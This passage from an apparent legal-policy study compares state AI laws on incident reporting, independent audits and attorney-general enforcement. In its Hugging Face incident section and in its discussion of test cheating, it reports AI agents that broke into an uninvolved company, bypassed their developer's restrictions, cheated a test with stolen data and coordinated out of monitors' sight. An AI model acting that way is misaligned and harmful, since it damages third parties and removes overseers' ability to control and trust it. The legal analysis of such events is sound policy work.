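Most judges would probably have admitted such an audit anyway, since evidence that a company followed accepted practice is common in negligence cases. The provision makes it harder for a plaintiff to keep the audit out but does not change the burden of proof. A frontier developer might benefit more if California accepts audits prepared for other states. Section 8898.1(h) directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, so an audit that a company had to buy under the Illinois Act might also help it defend a negligence suit in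 California.

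## Reporting discovered harm to the state

Companies often learn of harm from their AI systems before anyone else. The 2024 Colorado Act therefore required developers and deployers to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination they discovered, and the frontier laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. The frontier laws set far shorter deadlines than Colorado did, but they define a reportable incident so narrowly that a widely publicized AI cyberattack in July 2026 probably fell outside the definition.

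### Colorado's 90-day notice

Section 6-1-1703(7) of Colorado's 2024 act required a deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination to notify the attorney general "without unreasonable delay" and within 90 days. If the online lender from the earlier examples had discovered on March 1 that its credit-scoring tool had unlawfully disfavored recent immigrants, it would have had until May 30 at the latest.

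The developer's duty under § 6-1-1702(5) was wider. It had 90 days to disclose the known and foreseeable risks to the attorney general and to every deployer it knew of. The 90 days began when a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination, or when its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was "reasonably likely" to have done so. A credible report from one lender would therefore have required the developer to warn every other lender it knew was using the same tool.

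Companies had to report only *unlawful* treatment or impact, so a lender that filed a notice came close to admitting that it had broken civil rights law. The act's affirmative defense did not protect it from suits by refused applicants. The lender therefore had a reason to decide that the gap in approval rates was lawful and not report it, though the act's yearly review made it harder to avoid looking for discrimination. Neither company had to tell the refused applicants what it had discovered.

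The act's open-records exemption covered documents the attorney general demanded (§§ 6-1-1702(7) and 6-1-1703(9)) but did not mention the notices, so a journalist could perhaps have requested them unless another exception applied. Nobody tested this before the repeal.

### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | 2024 Colorado Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days from discovery | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
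| Who receives the report | Attorney general; known deployers too, if a developer reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Imminent risk to life | No special rule | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Only documents the attorney general demands | Yes | Yes | Yes |

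The two 72-hour rules differ in when the time starts. Suppose a developer's engineers see logs at 9 a.m. on Monday that would convince a reasonable person that an incident has occurred, and a company committee agrees at 9 a.m. on Friday. In Illinois, the report would be due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. New York's § 1422(3) allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, so the developer could argue that it has until the following Monday. A court should reject that argument, because otherwise a company could extend its deadline by delaying the meeting.

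The reports need to cover only a few short items, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. In § 6 of SB 53, the California Legislature justified its exemption by finding that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

Keeping incident reports secret is reasonable while an attack is still in progress, but the secrecy has no end date. The states will publish only anonymized, aggregated information once a year. The laws cover so few developers that an agency may have to either write almost nothing about an incident or make the company easy to identify. Colorado required developers to warn their customers as well as the state, but the frontier laws contain no similar duty.

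New York's records exemption also appears to contain a copying error. California put the duty to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments in its section on transparency, and its records exemption refers to that section. New York moved the duty to § 1422, on reporting, but its exemption still refers to § 1421. A court would probably exempt the summaries anyway, because § 1421 requires the framework that governs the underlying assessments.

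### The debt to data-breach law

The frontier reports derive more directly from data-breach law than from Colorado's notice. The drafting record traced the 72-hour limit and the wording on delay to breach law. The frontier laws also use two of its standard terms, unauthorized access and "exfiltration" (copying data out of a company's systems).

But the frontier laws left out two important parts of breach notification laws. In California, a company that loses people's unencrypted personal data generally has to notify them even if no one has misused it, but a developer that loses its model weights has to report only if someone is physically injured. Breach notices also go to the people at risk, while frontier reports go to a state office that keeps them confidential. KQED similarly noted that no mandatory public disclosure rule for AI incidents matches the one for hacked companies.

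### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Section 1420(4) of the RAISE Act, § 22757.11(d) of SB 53 and § 5 of the Illinois General Assembly's act define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any of four events:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
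3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

One injury is enough to require a report under SB 53's categories for theft of weights and loss of control, but no amount of property damage is. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys a hospital chain's billing records, causing $900 million in losses. If nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty to report, because the loss is also below the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk. If the disruption injures one patient, the developer must report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes "major property damage" under loss of control, but the statute does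 not.

The injury requirement makes the least sense for stolen weights. If a foreign government copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then, the thief might have used the model for months, and investigators might be unable to connect the injury to the theft. SB 53's whistleblower chapter (Labor Code § 1107(c)(1)) has a wider definition that also counts theft leading to damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects but does not widen the developer's duty to report.

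The injury requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights is not a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone, even if the thief is about to use the weights in an attack. The rule would mostly apply when someone has already been injured and others are still in danger.

A state emergency office would probably not need a developer's report to learn of an incident that caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, but the report might explain the model's role.

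The original RAISE Act covered more events than California's law. Theft of model weights, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, had to be reported if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. When New York's legislators adopted California's definition in 2026, they kept their own short reporting deadline but applied it to far fewer events.

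### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, though nobody had told them to attack another company. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models independently compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish. Only SB 53 was in force at the time, but the result would be the same under all three definitions.

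| Kind of incident | Does the event qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | No | Nobody was injured, and no public account describes unauthorized access to OpenAI's weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | The losses were far below $1 billion, and nobody was hurt |
| Loss of control | No | OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, but nobody was injured |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable, probably not | It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |

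The deception category has several requirements, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it is uncertain whether each was met. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company, but they may only have been using every available means to complete the task. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models had collaborated through message boards without human involvement. That suggests OpenAI's monitoring missed a lot, but it does not prove that the models hid anything from the company. Tricking Hugging Face would not count, because the statute covers only deception of the developer.

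Sources disagree about whether the law's exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exception covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, so the exception probably does not apply.

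Arnold and Llerena regard the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible harm to some degree, and this event caused limited losses and no injuries. The argument for reporting is stronger than they allow, though, because the event involved an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, two of the three routes to disaster in the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. Still, the state would have to show that the incident made a loss above $1 billion, or more than 50 casualties, materially more likely, and the statute does not specify the baseline for that comparison.

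Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at California's emergency office, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His statement does not bind a court, but a developer facing a similar event would probably rely on it.

No SB 53 report about the incident is publicly known, but such reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one voluntarily. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The public learned of the incident mainly from Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16, and from OpenAI, which announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

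Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident cannot produce an early report if the developer doesn't notice the incident, and a wider definition would not solve that problem. Colorado's 90-day deadline had the same weakness.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The frontier laws also require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not any harm has occurred. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule itself (§ 22757.12(d)), while in New York the office must agree to it.

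Colorado had no counterpart, because a deployer handed over its impact assessments only on request. Section 6-1-1705(1)(h) also left companies free to research and test a system before release, unless they tested it under real-world conditions. This made sense for discrimination, since an unreleased credit tool does not deny anyone a loan. But an unreleased frontier model can cause harm from inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

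The reporting duty covers "any assessment", and the law sets no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting tied to risk assessments can lead companies to skip them or make them less rigorous. A company that looks hard for dangerous behavior has more to report than one that runs a few easy tests. The duty to follow a published framework limits this incentive because the framework must cover internal use, but the company decides how demanding the framework is.

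The summaries might still have given California some warning. If OpenAI had assessed the risk that models under test would escape, its summary would have included what it concluded. But the summary could have left out past escapes, because the duty covers risk assessments, not individual events.

States also differ in what they can do with the summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider passing them to the attorney general. California's and Illinois's sharing provisions list incident reports but not these summaries, and both states limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena object that information about unreleased models may matter most to federal officials responsible for national security. The secrecy is defensible because the summaries could describe weaknesses that would interest an attacker, but a federal agency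 can protect the summaries too.

### Broader triggers and too many reports

After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. Arnold and Llerena's more detailed proposal would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. It would also require reports of events that reveal unexpected abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of a company's safeguards.

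Their best argument is that the state needs a report before it can investigate whether an incident involved deception or a materially greater risk. The present definition leaves the first judgment to the developer, which has an interest in deciding that the event does not qualify.

The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that minor reports would overwhelm small state offices. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If five developers each ran 10,000 tests a week and a model tried to get around its limits in 1 percent of them, a rule covering every attempt would produce 500 reports a week, and staff could easily miss a serious one. Companies would also have to do paperwork while trying to contain a real incident.

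This is a good objection to reporting every attempt, but a weak one to reporting only serious events. A state could require reports when someone steals model weights, when a model escapes a closed environment, or when it enters another organization's systems without permission. These events seem rare enough for a small office to handle. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI announcing its own, and the three companies together would have filed only a handful of reports.

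Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could reduce the burden of reporting by sending a brief notice first and a full account after it has dealt with the incident, and by grouping less urgent events into periodic reports. The full account matters because the "short and plain statement" now required need not explain how the developer detected the incident, how hard it was to stop or whether earlier incidents had given warning.

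Colorado required developers to give notice when a system was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination, even without proof of harm. A frontier law could use the same wording to require a report when loss of control is reasonably likely to lead to injury or major damage, which would cover stolen weights before anyone uses them.

New York may be able to widen its rule without a new statute. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and the examples it gives are not exhaustive. A developer might argue that the office cannot use this power to get around the legislature's definition of a critical safety incident. California has less room to act because its emergency office can make rules only about which federal reporting standards to accept, and the Department of Technology's yearly review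 covers the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model, but not which incidents a developer must report.

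## Independent audits

Under the risk programs and incident reports described so far, a company mostly judges itself. In an independent audit, an outsider checks the company. New York City has required one since 2023 for some software used in hiring, and the results have been poor. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a very different audit of the largest frontier developers. It avoids some of New York City's mistakes, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

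### What a bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

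The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 50 and 30 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The audit includes a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, but not for age or disability.

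A ratio of 0.6 is well below the four-fifths threshold that federal hiring guidelines treat as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women do so, the ratio for women is 0.67. This measure can mislead when an employer interviews only the top ten scorers, because a tool could put equal numbers of men and women above the median and still give all ten places to men. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, likewise objected that the required measures do not match how employers use the tools.

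### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

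The sample was not typical of the city. It came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and included some employers already known to have posted audits. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because when an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell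 whether the law required it.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have held back the bad ones. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Some auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result would be rational, because a low ratio is useful evidence for someone suing the employer for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year.

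Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count. It also shows that some employers publish unfavorable figures.

The larger problem was that in 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected all 50, the selection rate for women would be 30 of 150, or 20 percent, and the ratio would fall from the published 0.6 to 0.4. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 53 percent and the ratio 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could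 have been below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants of unknown race or sex resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Auditors could also use data that had little to do with the employer. The rules let employers pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, and allow test data when there is too little real data. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute such problems to the rules, which largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

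### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

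The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's records and called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints. Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

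The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations, some of them about the auditor's independence. The accounts do not give the number of companies involved. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something, and the check did not cover employers that had published nothing.

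Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt list among the Comptroller's findings that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to start looking for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the department relied on complaints for its evidence and most of the test complaints were misrouted.

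### The audit clause in the frontier bills

The 2024 Colorado Act had no outside audit requirement for a frontier law to copy, since deployers assessed their own systems. A separate Colorado statute on bias in insurance algorithms does not require independent audits either (Groves et al.).

The frontier bills also had audit clauses, but none became law in California or New York. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and legislators cut the clauses from the RAISE bill and SB 53 before passing the two bills.

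The laws that passed there require large developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators. The law firm Cooley describes the Illinois Act as a move from transparency to verification.

### Who audits, and what they see

The audit rules are in § 10(d) of the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly, and Cooley's summary of the enacted law agrees with them on the main points. A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with § 10, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Section 10 contains the framework duty, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on misleading statements.

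The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI safety does not yet have standards as settled. Groves and colleagues found that some of New York City's auditors, who also lacked settled standards, borrowed a general assurance standard or used another organization's draft criteria.

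The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but the act does not settle who decides which materials qualify. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or banning notes and copies. These precautions are sensible for a document that explains how a model could help make a pathogen, but a ban on notes could make it impossible to audit thousands of pages of test logs carefully.

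The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with § 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff real responsibility for them;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
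- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks to see the report, the developer may still provide the redacted version. The attorney general therefore has no right under § 10(d) to read the removed passages, although the auditor has read them and the developer must keep them. Illinois could have granted that right, as SB 1047 would have done in California, since the Illinois act already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests.

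### Outcomes and conformity

| | Local Law 144 | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use a covered hiring tool | Large frontier developers |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with § 10, including the developer's own framework |
| Standard for passing | None | Substantial compliance |
| Where the report goes | Employer's website | Developer's website, state agency and attorney general |
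| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

A bias audit calculates a number from outcomes. If a tool advances women at 60 percent of the rate of men, the ratio is the same however good the company's paperwork is. The Illinois audit checks whether the developer met its obligations. Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test every new model for help with pathogens and add safeguards to any model that scores above 80. The auditor can check whether the test took place before release, what the model scored and who approved the decision. If the model scored 75, the auditor can report full compliance, even if biologists would consider a model that scored 40 dangerous.

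The Illinois act calls for audit recommendations only on complying with § 10 and does not require anyone to test a model, though an auditor may comment on weak safeguards. Cooley suggests that AI audits involve verifying that safeguards work, which is more than the act requires.

The audit would be most useful in a dispute about whether a company had followed its own framework. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, outsiders could not see the internal assessment OpenAI relied on. An auditor could have read it and would have had to state whether OpenAI had substantially complied. The auditor's finding would not have bound a court, but it would have given the attorney general an informed opinion from someone other than the company and its critics.

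The audit also doesn't cover incident reports, which fall under § 15 rather than the section that the auditor checks. A developer that reported a critical safety incident a month late might therefore still get a clean audit. An auditor could address incidents only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. Yet § 17 lets a federal law replace the Illinois Act only if the federal law's audits cover incident reporting.

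### Do New York City's problems recur?

The Illinois Act largely prevents companies from deciding for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer in New York City can avoid Local Law 144 by deciding that a tool is only one factor among several, but coverage under the Illinois Act depends on revenue and computing power, which a company cannot redefine. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. A company might still dispute its computing total, which outsiders can't easily check, but only a few companies are anywhere near the threshold. Developers keep considerable discretion over the content of their frameworks.

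Auditors should also have better access to data in Illinois than in New York City. Most New York City employers rent their hiring tools, and the law puts no duties on the vendors. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over data and that confidentiality agreements made it harder to obtain. In Illinois, the company under audit trained the model and holds the records, and the act requires it to share them.

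The auditor's dependence on its client carries over from New York City to Illinois. Some early audits in New York City were done by another department of the same employer. The Illinois Act prohibits this, along with fees that depend on the result. But even with a fixed fee, an auditor that expects to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. This pressure could be stronger in Illinois, where auditors would compete for a handful of very large clients. Three firms produced over half of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and the market for frontier audits will probably be even smaller.

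The Illinois Act also does not clearly stop an auditor from selling the same client other services. Some auditors in New York City thought that advising a client on how to fix its problems was compatible with independence, and one said that working closely with clients on their data made for better audits. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 federal law on corporate accounting, prohibits the auditors of public companies from selling them certain other services. In Illinois, this would depend on whether a consulting contract counts as a "financial interest". A rule like the one for accountants would remove the doubt. Letting the state assign auditors, with developers paying into a common fund, would go further by taking away the client's power to replace a strict auditor.

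Passive enforcement could recur too. The Illinois attorney general will receive every audit report, so a missing one will be obvious, whereas New York City has no central collection and researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. But § 15(d) requires the attorney general and the Illinois agency to review incident reports, and no similar provision requires them to review audits. If nobody reads the audit reports closely, they could end up like the 32 audits that New York City's staff checked and mostly passed. Illinois will have few enough reports that one competent official could read them all in a few weeks.

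Cooley warns clients that an audit report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits. The same fear probably kept some New York City employers from publishing their audits. An Illinois developer would risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to publish, which may not deter a company with billions in revenue if the report is bad enough. But the auditor's signature and the state's list of developers would make the failure hard to hide.

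### California's register of auditors

California has addressed who may be an auditor. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, the law on voluntary verification organizations. The governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for independent third-party AI audits, Ramos reported for a local news station, although Illinois had set rules for its own auditors two months earlier.

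According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. An auditor must give its client a signed statement that the audit followed the law, and it may not take on an audit if it has an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, because the state accountancy board already oversees them.

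The legislature weakened one of the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply for one soon after signing a favorable report.

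Supporters argued that the public needs some assurance that AI systems are safe, and that third-party audits can provide it only if people can trust the auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) presented audits as a way to build that trust. The auditing firm BABL AI also backed the bill, according to an article on its own site (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). The firm had a commercial reason, since it was among the three busiest auditors under Local Law 144 and registration could keep out cheaper and less careful rivals.

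The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed the bill in a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee (BSA (2025)). Its members would be among the companies audited. Industry had made its case more fully in New York City, where hiring platforms and software vendors argued that Local Law 144 was too broad and burdensome. One platform proposed using an internal team instead of an independent auditor, which would have saved money but removed the main reason to trust the audit's result.

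The register does little to establish auditors' competence. The official summary describes fees, disclosures and conduct rules, but no examination or minimum technical skill. The register may also cover few audits of frontier models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described an earlier version as setting minimum standards for audits conducted under state statutes. If the final definition is still limited to those audits, the register will not by itself lead to any audit of a frontier model in California, because SB 53 doesn't require one.

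## Enforcement by the attorney general alone

A late incident report or a bad audit has legal consequences only if someone brings a case, and the 2024 Colorado Act and the three frontier laws leave that almost entirely to the state attorney general. The frontier laws kept this arrangement nearly unchanged but changed the penalties. Colorado's maximum penalty rose with the number of people affected, while the frontier laws cap penalties at amounts a company with billions in revenue could easily afford.

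### Colorado's rule

Section 6-1-1706 of the Colorado General Assembly's 2024 act gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it. This excluded the state's district attorneys, who normally share enforcement of consumer-protection law. The section also made every violation an unfair trade practice, which let the attorney general use the penalties and court orders in the state's Consumer Protection Act.

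That act allows injured consumers to sue as well (§ 6-1-113), so the drafters needed another clause to bar private suits under the AI act. Section 6-1-1706(6) provided that the AI act was no basis for a private right of action for violations of it "or any other law". A refused loan applicant could still sue for discrimination under older civil rights statutes, but not over the lender's failure to complete an impact assessment.

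Legislators usually give two reasons for letting only the attorney general enforce a law. A single office can apply a new law consistently, which matters when the law uses open terms such as "reasonable care" and the same office writes the rules. Companies also oppose bills that allow class actions, which can be expensive to settle even when the claim is weak.

The main objection is that one office can bring only a few cases. Suppose 2,000 businesses in Colorado used covered tools and the attorney general could sue five of them a year. The average business would then face a suit once in 400 years. This objection is much weaker for the frontier laws, which cover only a handful of large developers. A small team with the right expertise could monitor all of them. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that California's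 attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### The same enforcer, with new agencies beside it

| | 2024 Colorado Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation, counted for each consumer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
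| Penalty for a missing registration | None | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Private suits under the act | Barred | None, except by whistleblowers | None | None |

California's § 22757.15(b) and Illinois's § 25(b) expressly reserve penalty suits to the attorney general. New York's § 1427 provides only that the attorney general "may" sue, but it denies a private right of action. Illinois goes further by making frontier models an exclusively state matter (§ 35), so Chicago cannot write and enforce its own rules.

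The frontier laws separate the office that sues from the office that receives most of the information. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general receive incident reports and update the law's definitions by regulation, according to the outline in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. An emergency office is better placed to respond to an attack, and a company may be franker with officials who cannot sue it, but the prosecutor may learn of a violation late. Illinois avoids this by requiring developers to report to both offices, while New York's new office only has to consider passing reports on.

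That office, inside the Department of Financial Services, is the closest thing to a specialist regulator in any of the four statutes. Under § 1428 of the New York State Senate's rewritten act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Illinois copied the scheme but requires renewal every year.

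Both states charge developers for the cost of administering the law. If New York's office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. The fees may matter more than the fines because they pay for staff who can read companies' frameworks and question companies about them, without the office having to compete for money in the state budget.

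The registration rules apply from January 1, 2027, so by then New York's office needs a filing form, a way to calculate the fees, a channel for incident reports and a confidential channel for summaries of internal-use risk. After notice and a hearing, the office itself can only charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, and collect unpaid fees. If the office concludes that a company has ignored its own safety framework, it has to ask the attorney general to sue.

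### What a violation costs

Colorado's Consumer Protection Act caps civil penalties at $20,000 per violation and counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved (§ 6-1-112(1)(a)). A lender that refused 5,000 applicants without giving them the required explanation would therefore have risked up to $100 million in penalties. A court could have imposed far less, and the lender could have argued that some violations, such as a missing risk program, did not involve any particular consumer.

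Penalties on this scale partly make up for rare enforcement. Suppose the lender saved $20 per applicant by leaving out the explanations, or $100,000 in all. If it had a one-in-400 chance of being sued and fined the maximum, its expected penalty would be $250,000, more than it saved.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for a frontier developer. Suppose a company skips a month of testing that its framework promised, and the earlier release brings in an extra $40 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win, the maximum penalty of $1 million would take one-fortieth of the gain. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion.

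New York and Illinois allow penalties of $3 million for later violations, which changes little. None of the three laws defines how to count violations when a company leaves a framework unpublished for a year. If a court treated each day or each model as a separate violation, the total could become large, but the text offers little support for that reading. New York provides for a daily penalty only in the registration section, which suggests that the legislature deliberately left one out elsewhere.

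Copying Colorado's method of counting violations per person would not have solved the problem. Each refused applicant suffers a separate harm, so a penalty per person grows with the damage, and a small lender pays less than a national bank. A missing safety framework deprives the whole public of the same document at once, so a court would have to count either one violation or one for every resident of the state. At $20,000 per person, New York's roughly 20 million residents would produce an absurd penalty of $400 billion.

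A percentage cap suits this kind of violation better than a flat one. The vetoed SB 1047 capped a first penalty at 10 percent of training cost, or $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion. A flat cap is easier to pass and to apply, but its effect shrinks as companies grow.

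A judgment that a company broke its own safety promises would damage its reputation, and victims of a later accident might use it as evidence of negligence. For the largest developers, these consequences probably deter violations more than the fine does.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California did not rely on SB 53's penalty section in its first major case over the July attack on Hugging Face. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its tests while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew could behave destructively.

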